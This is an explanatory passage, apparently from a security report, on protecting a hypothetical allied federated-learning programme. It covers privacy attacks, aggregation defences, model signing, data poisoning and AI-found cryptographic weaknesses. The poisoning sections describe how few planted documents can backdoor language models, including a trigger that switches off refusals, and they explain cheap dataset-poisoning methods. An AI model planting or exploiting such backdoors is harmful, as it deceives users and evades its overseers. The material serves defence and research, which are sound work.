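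A sonobuoy classifier may well resemble those too, because engineers often turn sound into a spectrogram, a picture of how its frequencies change over time, and give that to a fairly small network. B should therefore have its own engineers attack its updates before sending any abroad. Larger batches and more training steps per round would make the attack harder with little downside.

Uncertainty about these attacks has already helped to end one project. Two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. According to Valadi and colleagues, Sweden's privacy regulator concluded that the model weights might let one provider reconstruct the other's patient data. They add that Swedish officials have since become more favourable to the method, provided that each project has a risk assessment.

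### What the finished model reveals

Every partner also receives the finished model, which can reveal information about the training data even if the updates are protected. Models tend to make more confident predictions on examples they were trained on. A membership inference attack uses this tendency to work out whether a particular record was in the training set.

Attacks that try to identify a model's training data often have only modest success on ordinary data. In *Res-MIA* (2026), which tests attacks on a federated model trained on small photographs, a simple confidence test correctly identified 80% of the training pictures but also wrongly flagged 38% of the others. *Improving Parameter-Efficient Federated Learning with Differentially Private Refactorization* (2026) reports attacks that were right up to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

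Small datasets are more exposed to attacks that infer which records a model was trained on. In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited the public to attack federated models it had trained on soybean and dog genes. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (de Carvalho Bertoli, 2026) describes the most successful attack on the soybean models that had no privacy protection. Four participants had trained models to predict seed colour from 125,767 gene variants, and the attacker controlled the aggregator and had the help of one participant. For each of 73 plants, the attacker had to identify which participant, if any, had trained on it. The attack combined eight signals of the model's confidence and was right 53% of the time, compared with about 26% for guessing.

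Some records were more exposed than that average indicates. In a separate test on the helpful participant's model, a simpler method correctly identified 12 of the 13 plants used in training and wrongly flagged at most one of 103 others. De Carvalho Bertoli acknowledges that training the models on very few plants, a hundred times each, favours the attacker.

To use such a test on the sonobuoy model, an attacker would need a copy of the recording they wanted to check. Someone who had stolen a recording from A could check whether B and C had also trained on it, and so learn whether A had shared it. An adversary would probably care more about whether C had any recordings of the adversary's newest submarine. NIST tested a similar question with the dogs by asking attackers whether an update included any hounds. Their answers were barely better than random guessing, according to NIST's *Genomic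 Data PETs Testbed & Dioptra Webinar* (2026).

Attempts to reconstruct genes that identify an individual also did poorly at first, with accuracy below 10% on the soybeans. But the research organisation MITRE and Anthropic's model Claude each independently found a better way to handle the dog data and reached up to 40% accuracy. Another entrant used OpenAI's GPT-4o to build what NIST called a highly successful attack. Partners should therefore not assume that attackers will lack the skill.

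Language models can even repeat their training text. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that they memorise between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences, and more when a text appears repeatedly. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models memorise more, and that researchers have reconstructed certain books almost completely from models with public weights. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested fourteen books and recovered near-verbatim passages from commercial models, despite their safeguards.

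A model can reproduce text from its training data because it memorized the text or because the text is easy to predict. *Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026) used 1,024 examples from the training set to test two models trained on biology data. Given the first eight tokens (word fragments) of an answer, one model reproduced the next sixteen exactly in 42.4% of cases and the other in 49.7%. Measuring how much of this came from memory would require the same test on similar text that the models had never seen. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that only performance above the score on unseen text counts as extraction.

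The sonobuoy classifier returns probabilities, so nobody can make it output a recording. But if the partners train the agent they plan to add later using B's old intelligence reports, it might repeat parts of them to users in C. They could avoid this by leaving the reports out of training and letting the agent look them up, subject to the user's access rights.

### Secure aggregation and the problem of three partners

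The British and US governments ran joint prize challenges on privacy-preserving federated learning, with $1.6 million in prizes and separate teams of builders and attackers, according to NIST. Two defences matter most here. The first, secure aggregation, hides each update from the aggregator.

The aggregator is the obvious place to spy from. As *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) points out, it normally has every participant's individual update, which the other participants do not. Secure aggregation gives it only the total. One method uses random numbers that cancel out. Suppose the partners want to add updates to one weight of 1.0 from A, 1.2 from B and 0.8 from C. A and B secretly agree on the number 50, A and C on −30, and B and C on 7. In each pair, one partner adds the number and the other subtracts it:

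- A sends 1.0 + 50 − 30 = 21.0
- B sends 1.2 − 50 + 7 = −41.8
- C sends 0.8 + 30 − 7 = 23.8

The three messages add up to 3.0, the correct total, but the aggregator can't learn anything useful about an update from the message that contains it. Real systems draw the random numbers from a fixed range and wrap the sums around like a clock, so that every message is equally likely. Another method is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer add numbers without decrypting them. A third method is to do the addition inside protected hardware.

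All three reveal the total, and *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (2022) stresses that the total can leak information about one participant's data. The amount leaked depends partly on the number of participants. An alliance has only a handful of members, so its total can reveal more about each member than a phone company's total reveals about each of its million users.

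With only two partners, secure aggregation does not hide either partner's contribution from the other. If A and B's total is 2.2, A can subtract its own 1.0 to get B's 1.2. Stronger encryption would not help, because both partners need the total to use the model. When organisations train a model together, every participant normally receives the result, as *DHSA* (2022) describes.

With three partners, any two can work out the third's update by subtracting their own from the total. A and B together contributed 2.2 of the 3.0, so C's update must be 0.8. The scheme in *An Efficient and Multi-private Key Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2023) withstands an aggregator that conspires with up to N − 2 of N participants, or one of three countries. C has reason to worry that A and B will pool their updates, since they already share recordings that they withhold from C. An intruder who broke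 into both A's and B's systems could do the same subtraction without either government's knowledge.

If C entered five of its naval units as separate participants, the random numbers would hide which unit sent which update, but A and B could still subtract their own updates and obtain C's national total. Only adding more independent countries would help, but the model could also leak from each of them.

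### Differential privacy and what it costs

Differential privacy protects records even when an attacker sees the individual update. It adds random noise during training, so that the result would look much the same whether or not any one recording had been in the data. Formally, a training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible results,

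Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for cases in which the main limit fails. At ε = 1, adding or removing a recording can make a given result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from that allowance. At ε = 10 the factor is about 22,000, and at ε = 200 it has 87 digits, so the mathematical guarantee provides practically no protection. Real attacks may still fail at such settings, but partners can only find out by testing.

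The usual way to do this is to calculate a separate gradient for each recording, shrink any gradient that exceeds a fixed size, and add noise to the sum. The size limit restricts how much one recording can change the model, and the noise hides the change that remains.

de Carvalho Bertoli measured both the protection and its price on the soybean data, with δ set at 0.00001. The accuracy figures come from a separate simulation of 50 rounds of federated training, in which guessing would score about 25%.

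| Privacy setting | Attack accuracy (guessing: about 26%) | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 53% | About 93% |
| ε = 200 | 38% | 80–85% |
| ε = 10 | 25% | 16–47% |

At ε = 10 the attack failed, but the model was nearly useless. The exercise's organisers were more pessimistic. Christine Task of Knexus Research said at the NIST webinar that "we lost utility before we gained privacy". The most successful membership attacks worked about equally well at ε = 10, at ε = 200 and with no noise, and the best one succeeded 80% of the time against the most exposed participant. The two accounts differ partly because de Carvalho Bertoli followed one attack across all participants, while Task looked at the strongest attacks. There were also only 73 test plants, so a difference of ten percentage points amounts to about seven plants. The two accounts also measured accuracy on different data.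 The organisers chose ε so that every participant's model, except the smallest participant's, scored at least 70% on its own training data, which required an ε of 5 or more for the soybeans. De Carvalho Bertoli's 16–47% at ε = 10 is for plants that the model had not seen.

Noise can work better on other data. In *Improving Parameter-Efficient Federated Learning with Differentially Private Refactorization*, noise at ε = 9 substantially reduced the share of training records that attackers could identify. Task explained that the method works best with many individuals and few measurements of each, whereas genetic data has few individuals and many measurements. C's recordings have the same problem, with 500 files of 240,000 samples each. For genetic data, Task advised reducing the number of measurements before training. C could do this by summarising each recording as a few hundred numbers that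 describe its frequencies. It might lose some faint sounds, but it would need much less noise for the same ε.

A more basic problem is that the definition protects individual records, while most naval secrets concern groups of records. If δ is zero and each recording has a limit of ε, a group of k recordings has a limit of kε. Suppose C has 20 recordings of one submarine type and trains at ε = 1. The factor for the whole group is e²⁰, or about 485 million. An attacker may learn that C has been following that type of submarine for years, even if the attacker can't tell whether C has a particular recording. C could treat all 20 recordings as a single record, but it would then have to add much more noise.

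C should also add its noise before the update leaves the country. With three partners, C's noise has to be sufficient by itself, because A and B could subtract their own updates and noise from the total. This is less accurate than the approach open to partners who trust secure aggregation, who can each add a little noise so that the total contains enough for everyone.

### When a partner sends a bad update

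Federated learning also gives every partner a direct way to change everyone's model. Suppose A and B send 1.0 and 1.2 for some weight, and an intruder in C's network sends −20. Counting the partners equally, the mean is

(1.0 + 1.2 − 20) / 3 ≈ −5.9

so the model moves sharply in the direction that neither honest partner wanted. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) calls simple averaging "catastrophically fragile" for this reason, and notes that faulty hardware or a bad connection can produce a corrupt update as well. The weighted average has another weakness. It relies on each partner to report its own number of recordings, so C's intruder could claim to have trained on a million.

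Robust aggregation replaces the mean with a rule that tolerates some bad updates. The median, the middle value, is 1.0 in this example. If two of the three partners are honest, the median always lies between their values, however extreme the third partner's value is. A trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, so with three partners it equals the median. The aggregator usually applies either rule to each weight separately.

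Krum compares whole updates instead. If there are n participants and up to f of them may be bad, it adds up the squared distances from each update to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and keeps the update with the lowest total. If two more countries join, the five updates for a single weight might be 0.7, 1.0, 1.2, 1.3 and −20. With f = 1, Krum uses the two nearest neighbours of each update. It chooses 1.2, which has the lowest total at 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05, while the total for −20 is about 869. The median would be 1.0, the trimmed mean about 0.97 and the ordinary mean −3.16.

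Krum's guarantee requires at least 2f + 3 participants, where f is the number that may be bad, so tolerating one bad participant takes five. A programme among the Five Eyes would just meet that minimum. AUKUS has only three members, so Krum would compare each member's update with 3 − 1 − 2 = 0 neighbours. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) notes that the median and trimmed mean also require less computation, but the difference hardly matters with so few countries.

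All these rules treat an unusual update as a suspicious one. Suppose C is honest and sends 4.0 because sound behaves differently in its straits. The median of 1.0, 1.2 and 4.0 is 1.2, so C's recordings barely affect that weight. If this happens round after round, the shared model will work badly in C's waters. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) observes that most robust methods, including Krum, rely on participants having similar data. One remedy is to average each update with its nearest neighbours before applying the rule. With three partners, this does little for C, because averaging each value with its closest neighbour gives 1.1, 1.1 and 2.6, and the median of those is 1.1.

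A small alliance can also investigate an unusual update together, which would be impractical in a system with a million phones. When one country's update differs sharply from the others, the aggregator can pause the round while engineers from all three countries test the model with and without it, including on recordings from C's straits.

*Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* describes earlier work showing that a single malicious participant could plant hidden behaviour that survived averaging. Robust aggregation rules limit how far an attacker can push the model in one round, but careful attackers will avoid standing out, so the partners still need to test the finished model for backdoors.

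### Hiding updates while checking them

Secure aggregation conflicts with robust aggregation because it hides the individual updates that robust aggregation has to inspect. If an intruder replaces C's update of 0.8 with −20 in the earlier example, and the random numbers stay the same, the aggregator receives 21.0 from A, −41.8 from B and 3.0 from C. C's poisoned message looks the most ordinary of the three. The aggregator finds the total of −17.8 only after adding the messages together, and it cannot tell who caused it.

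Robust rules can also undo the protection of secure aggregation by revealing individual contributions that a sum would mix together. Krum sends every partner one country's complete update as the new result. With three partners, the median returns one country's exact number for each weight, though without identifying the country.

Several recent designs try to provide both protections. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* describes the two aims as contradictory. Its standard is that a limited number of colluding participants should learn nothing about the others' gradients, not even which ones are close together, while training still withstands a limited number of bad participants. *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (2026) combines the existing robust rules with a private form of coded computing, which spreads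 encoded pieces of a calculation over several machines. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) has the same two aims.

*DSFL* (2025) uses two servers and performs secure aggregation within groups. Grouping is a compromise that lets the aggregator compare group totals without seeing any member's update. But each group needs at least two members to hide their individual updates, and a median needs at least three groups to limit the influence of a bad one, so the smallest workable programme has six countries. Two servers are more practical for a small alliance. Each could hold one half of every update, split so that neither half reveals anything alone, and the servers could compare updates jointly without reassembling them. C would want to run one of the servers itself, because the protection disappears if the two operators combine their halves.

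Partners can also agree on a maximum size for updates and require each country to prove cryptographically that its update is within the limit without revealing the update itself. If the limit were 2, the intruder in C could send nothing lower than −2, and the mean would be about 0.07 instead of −5.9. The attack would cancel most of that round's progress but would not reverse it.

*Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* combines robust rules with differential privacy. If each country adds noise to its update before sending it, the aggregator can inspect the noisy version and reject an obvious outlier such as −20. But noise makes small manipulations harder to spot, and the soybean results suggest that it could reduce accuracy substantially. The combination still suits A, B and C better than secure aggregation alone, because C's noise protects its recordings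 even when A and B pool what they know.

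## Checking data and models received from a partner

In the hypothetical programme, A hosts the training computers and has just sent B version 5 of the shared classifier. B has used version 4 on its aircraft for a year without trouble. Robust aggregation may have limited what an intruder could do during training, but B saw only its own share of the training data. Its engineers must now decide whether version 5 is fit for their aircraft.

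### Accepting version 5

B's engineers start by confirming that the files are the ones A released. A model usually comes as several files: the weights, a description of the network's structure, and settings for turning sound into input. If A signed only the weights, an intruder could change the frequency range in the settings without invalidating the signature, and the classifier would never receive the low tones of a quiet submarine.

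OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) covers the whole bundle with one signature. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. A's software hashes every file, writes the hashes into a list called a manifest, and signs the manifest. B recalculates the hashes, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature with A's public key. The signature is in a separate file, so nobody has to repackage the model.

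B also has to know that the public key belongs to A. OMS accepts keys from a government's own certificate system, a bare key that an officer could hand over in person, or Sigstore, a set of open-source signing tools. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends that the training software obtain a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model, and that a public log record the signing. There is then no long-lived key to steal, and a rogue insider who signs a model in A's name leaves a trace. But an adversary could also read the public log and learn when A released a new submarine classifier, so the three governments would want a private log, which OMS allows.

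The signing tools are fairly new. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full release of the software in April 2025, two months before the specification came out. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the specification, says NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle site are adopting it. Sigstore's October 2025 release, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), was still labelled "Alpha", so a defence ministry using it should have expected to do some of its own testing.

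Next, B reads the bill of materials, which lists the model's components, training datasets, software, and any foundation model, meaning a large general model that developers adapt to a particular job. The developer's note *OMS model signature and other attestations* (ralphbean) distinguishes this inventory from the signature and from a build record, which describes how A produced the model. For version 5, the bill of materials might contain the following.

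| Entry | What A declares | What B should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | A general sound model from a public website | Who trained it, and on what? |
| Training recordings | The 8,000 used for version 4, plus 600 from A | Who labelled the new ones? |
| Software | 41 libraries, with version numbers | Does any have a known flaw? |
| Test result | 93% correct on A's recordings | In which waters? |

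Without the inventory, B might never have learned that A started from somebody else's model. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, began as inventories for ordinary software and added machine-learning models in 2023 and 2024 respectively. Sharif, in an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, objects that both formats document a model's history without cryptographic verification. A can sign the inventory, but that only proves A wrote it. If one of A's engineers forgot to list a dataset, B could not work that out from the weights. The signed file in OMS does not yet include training-data sources or hardware details, but its developers plan to add them, according to Maruseac and colleagues.

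Opening the weights can be dangerous in itself. Many engineers save models in Python's pickle format, which stores instructions for rebuilding the saved objects. Those instructions can call almost any function on the computer, so a malicious file can start copying B's documents as soon as someone loads it, before anyone runs the model. A safer format such as safetensors contains only the names, dimensions and values of the weights. B should require such a format and reject anything else at the gateway. If an old model exists only as a pickle file, engineers can convert it on a computer that they wipe afterwards. They also need to read any program code that A sends with the weights, because that code could be malicious even if the weights file is safe.

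B then runs version 5 on a computer with no outside connections and records every file and network address the software tries to reach. A classifier has no reason to open a network connection, so a single attempt justifies rejecting the delivery. The planned agent will be harder to test this way because it is designed to use tools. B will have to supply imitation tools, such as a copy of the records database filled with invented detections.

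The next step is to compare the new version with the old one. Suppose B plays both versions 1,000 recordings that A has never seen, and version 4 gets 900 right while version 5 gets 920. Version 5 might have corrected 50 mistakes and made 30 new ones, and B should pay more attention to those 30 than to the total. If they are spread over merchant ships and whales, they are probably a side effect of retraining. If 12 of them are the same type of submarine, and version 5 calls every one a fishing vessel, B should get an explanation from A before going any further.

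Someone other than the tester should approve the result and record the manifest's exact hash in the approval. If A sends a small fix the next morning, the fixed model is a different model and needs its own approval. Once version 5 is approved, B could fly it on one aircraft for a few weeks, showing the crew only version 4's answers while engineers compare the two. Whether C may rely on B's tests is partly a legal matter.

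B also keeps version 4, with its software and settings, so that it can return to that version if necessary. B needs a list of the versions it currently allows, because A's signature on an old version stays valid. Without that list, an intruder who cannot forge signatures could send B a genuine copy of version 2, which has a flaw that A fixed years ago. Version 4 may also have the same fault as version 5. If corrupted recordings entered the pool before version 3, going back one version will not help, and B will need either a much older model or the methods its analysts used before they had a model.

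### A valid signature on a corrupted model

A model can pass every check so far and still have been tampered with before A signed it. Google (2025) promotes model signing, but its assurance that users can trust a signed model assumes that the training infrastructure is "trustworthy and not compromised". This is a large assumption in an alliance, because the partner most likely to pass on a corrupted model is an honest one that does not know it has been attacked.

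The general sound model that A downloaded is an obvious way in for an attacker. Its developers may have trained it on a public dataset that is only a list of web addresses, with the recordings stored on thousands of other people's sites. Some of those sites lapse, and anyone who buys an expired address can replace the recordings there. CISA and its partner agencies call this split-view poisoning in their 2025 guidance on AI data security. They estimate that an attacker can often buy enough of a dataset to poison it for about $1,000, and in one case for $60. In another method, frontrunning, an attacker edits a site such as Wikipedia just before someone takes a scheduled copy, so volunteers have no time to undo the change. The agencies cite an analysis in which attackers could have poisoned up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

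A dataset's publisher can defeat split-view poisoning with little effort by listing a hash beside each address, so that users can discard any file that no longer matches. Hashes don't help against frontrunning, because the page is already poisoned when the publisher hashes it. The agencies suggest countering frontrunning by randomising the order in which pages are copied or by freezing edits until someone has reviewed them.

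The guidance's main recommendation for supplied data is a record of provenance, the verifiable history of where data came from and who changed it. CISA and the other agencies want this history kept in a signed database where people can add entries but not alter old ones. The recipient checks and signs each dataset on arrival. Anyone who later crops or relabels an item stores the result as a new entry. Before each training run, the software verifies the database's certificate. If the check fails, the engineers stop the run and audit the whole database.

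Provenance can't show that A's 600 new recordings are good, but it helps trace the effects of errors found later. If A learns next year that a contractor mislabelled 80 of them, all three countries can use the ledger to identify which model versions used those recordings and withdraw them. Without the ledger, they would have to suspect every model produced since the contractor started.

The agencies also advise buyers to consider demanding a formal certificate from the supplier of a dataset or model, attesting that it contains no "known compromised data". This covers only problems the supplier already knows about, so A could have signed it in good faith just before discovering the contractor's errors. Evidence of how the supplier looked for problems is more useful. The guidance recommends that suppliers describe their filtering and provide test results, and that recipients review these claims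 before accepting a model. It acknowledges that filtering data on the scale of the web remains "a best-effort endeavor".

NATO's advice covers data quality, with little about attackers. NATO says it approved the public version of its Data Quality Framework on 6 August 2025. NATO (2025) lists seven dimensions on which allies should assess data: accuracy, completeness, consistency, uniqueness, timeliness, validity and granularity. NATO also asks allies to store the scores with the data, together with the data's provenance, which it uses to mean origin and authenticity, and its lineage, meaning each later move and change. A common vocabulary like this would save A, B and C many meetings. For example, C could see at once that A's new recordings lack depth readings or that someone had already filtered them.

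The framework's public summary mentions neither poisoning nor digital signatures, and a poisoned recording could score very well on its scales. If an intruder added three faint tones to a submarine recording and labelled it "fishing vessel", the recording could still be complete, recent, unique, detailed, correctly formatted and consistent with other records. It would fail only on accuracy, and only someone who knew what the vessel really was would notice. The framework does encourage anomaly detection, which might catch a clumsy attacker. NATO's lineage records would also be much stronger evidence if people had to sign each change they made, as the 2025 guidance proposes.

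### How little poison a model needs

Until recently, researchers mostly assumed that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens of text.

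The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set to try to create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. Each document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The model was meant to write normally until the phrase appeared and then produce gibberish.

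The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size. After the trigger, perplexity, the usual measure of how unpredictable text is, rose by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already means visibly damaged text. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. An attacker who needed 0.1%, the share used in an earlier study, would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

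Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in other settings. They trained a partly trained model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B (trained the finished model further on examples) to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples they needed. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved similarly.

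This finding fits poorly with guidance that CISA had helped to publish five months earlier, which advised adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned data and the model "forgets" the poison. If the number of poisoned examples matters and their share of the data does not, mixing in more clean data helps very little. Training on clean data afterwards may help somewhat more. When the researchers continued training the language-switching models on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison.

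The figure of 250 may not hold for other behaviours or larger models. The backdoors tested produced only gibberish or a change of language, and training an agent to quietly leak files in one particular situation might take many more examples. The largest model tested had 13 billion weights. Most importantly, Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors survive the extra training that turns a raw model into a product, and they describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive. One previous study found that similar gibberish backdoors survived. Another found that backdoors lasted better in larger models, but those backdoors were not planted during the initial training.

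We can also infer little about sonobuoys from that number. Two hundred and fifty recordings would be about 3% of the 8,000 used to train the common model, and that many would be hard to slip past people who know the data. At thirty seconds each, all 8,000 take about 67 hours to play, so two analysts could listen to every recording in a week. This is feasible because the dataset is small, and I expect few AI developers could do the same. Analysts might miss a very faint trigger, but they would notice a submarine recording labelled "fishing vessel".

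The agent is much more exposed because it will depend on a language model trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Filtering software can remove some poisoned text, but Souly and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which a model learned a planted response to prompts that never appeared in its training data, so a filter searching for the trigger would find nothing.

### What 300 clean tests are worth

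Suppose version 5 gives a badly wrong answer on a fraction p of recordings. The chance that n independent tests reveal no failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1% and n at 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%. If B runs 300 tests and sees no failure, it can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. This limit is roughly 3/n, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. For rare targets, B will have far too few recordings. After twenty tests without a failure on one type of submarine, B can say only that the failure rate is below about 14%, at the same confidence.

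These figures apply to recordings like the ones B tested, but an attacker will choose an input that B is unlikely to try. If the trigger is three short tones in a fixed order, each at one of 1,000 possible frequencies, there are a billion possible combinations. Even if every test recording contained one random combination, 300 tests would have a 0.00003% chance of including the right one, and a million tests would have a 0.1% chance. The adversary's submarines would play the right combination whenever the adversary wanted version 5 to miss them, and it would miss them every time, even though B's claim of a failure rate below 1% would be true.

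B also cannot expect a phrase close to the trigger to reveal a backdoor. Souly and colleagues tested phrases that closely resembled their triggers and found that the models still behaved normally almost every time. Monitoring accuracy can also miss a backdoor, which need not change measured accuracy at all until somebody uses it. In their 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners suggest that a slow decline in accuracy probably means the world has changed, while an abrupt one may mean tampering. This is sensible advice for detecting crude poisoning.

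But B holds the weights, so its engineers can do better than random trials. Some detectors search for the trigger directly. For each possible answer, the software looks for the faintest sound that pushes many different recordings towards that answer. If a barely audible sound makes the model label every recording a fishing vessel, while it takes a loud one to make it label them all whales, the engineers have found either a backdoor or a natural weakness, and should fix it in both cases. The search works best when the trigger is a fixed sound added to the recording. It could easily miss a trigger such as a slight change in the rhythm of a propeller.

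Other detectors examine the numbers inside a model while it runs. In 2024 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on language models in which the company had planted backdoors. A simple detector separated prompts that would set off the bad behaviour from prompts that would not, scoring above 99% on a scale where guessing earns 50%. But it recognises a trigger only when the trigger arrives, so it is more useful as an alarm in the aircraft than as a test in B's acceptance laboratory. Backdoors that researchers plant for an experiment may also be easier to detect than those planted by an intelligence service.

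Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no practical number of queries will reveal. The backdoor relies on a digital signature check hidden inside the model, so finding a working trigger is as hard as forging a signature. Someone who can inspect the weights may still find this backdoor, but the researchers also showed that some simple kinds of model can contain backdoors that even inspecting the weights may not reveal.

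False alarms are less of a problem for B than for a public website that hosts models. Suppose a detector catches 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. A site with 10,000 models, 100 of them backdoored, would get 95 true alarms and 495 false ones. B receives perhaps four new versions a year, so it can expect a false alarm about once every five years. B can therefore use a sensitive detector and investigate every alarm thoroughly.

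The most useful check may be to compare version 5's outputs with those of a second model that B trains itself. CISA and its partners recommend combining several distinct models, since poisoning may affect only some of them. B could train a small classifier on its own 1,500 recordings and run it beside version 5. The small classifier would be worse overall, but it would not contain a backdoor that came from A's data or from the starting weights A downloaded. If version 5 outputs "fishing vessel" and B's own model outputs "submarine", the crew has reason to look again. This check works even on triggers nobody has thought of, provided that B keeps the two models separate and does not start both from the same public model.

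### Testing together without opening the archives

Each partner has recordings that would improve everyone's tests, and each has reasons to hide them. If A has 20 recordings of a particular submarine, B has 30 and C has 10, the partners can run 60 tests between them. Sixty clean results support a failure rate below about 5%, compared with 14% for A's alone, as long as the recordings are reasonably independent. (Twenty recordings of one boat on one afternoon are closer to a single test.)

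This is easy for the common model because all three countries hold the weights, so each can test it at home and report its results. The other two have to trust the report, and a partner in a hurry could keep retesting until it got a result it liked. To prevent this, each country can send the others a hash of its test set before it receives the model. The hash reveals practically nothing about large sound files, but the country cannot swap recordings later without changing the hash. If there is a dispute, a small team that all three trust can inspect the files.

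Checking a model is harder when both its weights and the test data are secret. A and B keep their further-trained model from C, but might like to know how it performs on C's straits. C will not send its recordings to A, and A will not send the weights to C. They could bring both to an isolated computer in a room that each side guards, and let only the scores leave. They could also use a computer whose hardware proves to both sides what software it is running, through attestation. A third option is secure multi-party computation, in which computers in each country exchange encrypted pieces of a calculation and reveal only the result. The 2025 guidance recommends this for running models as well as training them, but warns that privacy-preserving methods can require a lot of computation. A classifier with a few million weights and a few hundred test recordings seems fairly well suited to this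 method, since the partners can let the calculation run overnight.

All of these protect the inputs, but the scores can still reveal C's labels. Suppose C allows A to submit as many models as it likes against 200 hidden recordings and reports the exact number correct. A's engineers could submit two models that give different answers on only one recording, and the change in the score would show which answer was right. They could repeat this to recover C's labels one at a time. They could also tune the model until it passed C's test, which would make the test worthless. C should allow only a few submissions per version, round the scores, and replace some of the recordings each year.

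Even a rounded score for each type of vessel shows which types C has recorded. C could report only "pass" or "fail" for the whole set, but then A would not know what to fix. A reasonable compromise would be to name broad groups, such as "submarines in shallow water", and to discuss anything more specific in person. C's engineers will sometimes know exactly why version 5 fails but be unable to tell A. The partners should plan for this, because it is likely to be common.

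### When the signature algorithm fails

B's process for accepting a model starts with a signature, and the mathematics behind signatures looks less likely to stay secure than it did a year ago. AI systems found weaknesses in several algorithms during 2026. None of these weaknesses lets an attacker forge A's signature on version 5 today, assuming A uses a modern algorithm with a large enough key, but they show how quickly confidence in an algorithm can change.

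HAWK was a candidate for a new American standard for digital signatures that could withstand quantum computers, which may one day break most of the signatures now in use. It had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster attack on it in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000 in usage costs. The researcher who guided the model was not an expert in that branch of cryptography. Several copies of the model worked in parallel, and one rejected the key idea before another showed that it worked.

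The attack exploits a hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematical structure. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, it cuts the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to attack, but users would have to double the key size to regain the original security, and small keys were much of HAWK's appeal. The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme on 29 July, the day after publication. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the standards process worked as intended. A joint programme that had built HAWK into its equipment early would have been left relying on a withdrawn scheme.

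The finding about RSA concerns old equipment. RSA is a signature and encryption method from the 1970s whose strength depends on the length of the key. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents, working with cryptographers, made it easier to forge signatures under 1024-bit keys and found an easier way to factor the keys. Keys of 2048 bits and more remain secure. According to the headline of Antipov (2026), *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, one forgery takes four billion queries. If those queries had to go to the machine that holds A's key, at a thousand a second, the attack would take 46 days, and A ought to notice. But a 1024-bit key in a forgotten gateway could stay in service for another decade while attacks on it get easier.

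The official answer is to replace old algorithms with quantum-resistant ones. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that new purchases for US national security systems must use them from 1 January 2027. Yet in the same week as the NSA's reminder, Anthropic disclosed a method that weakens the mathematics behind ML-DSA, the main new signature standard, and ML-KEM, its companion for encryption. The company said that the method breaks neither in practice but left it "somewhat less confident" in both over the long run. Sabin (2026) reports in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that independent cryptographers found the method would take far more computing power than existing attacks, which are themselves impractical.

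OpenAI and Anthropic then said that unreleased models had found further weaknesses in internet cryptography, which they also described as no immediate threat (Chowdhary, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic*). The companies have not named the affected algorithms. According to the newsletter BagheeraAltered (2026), in *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where*, Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting certificate authorities' keys for P-256, a very widely used signature method, on 15 March 2027. That is little more than three months' notice, and a military procurement office would struggle to respond in that time.

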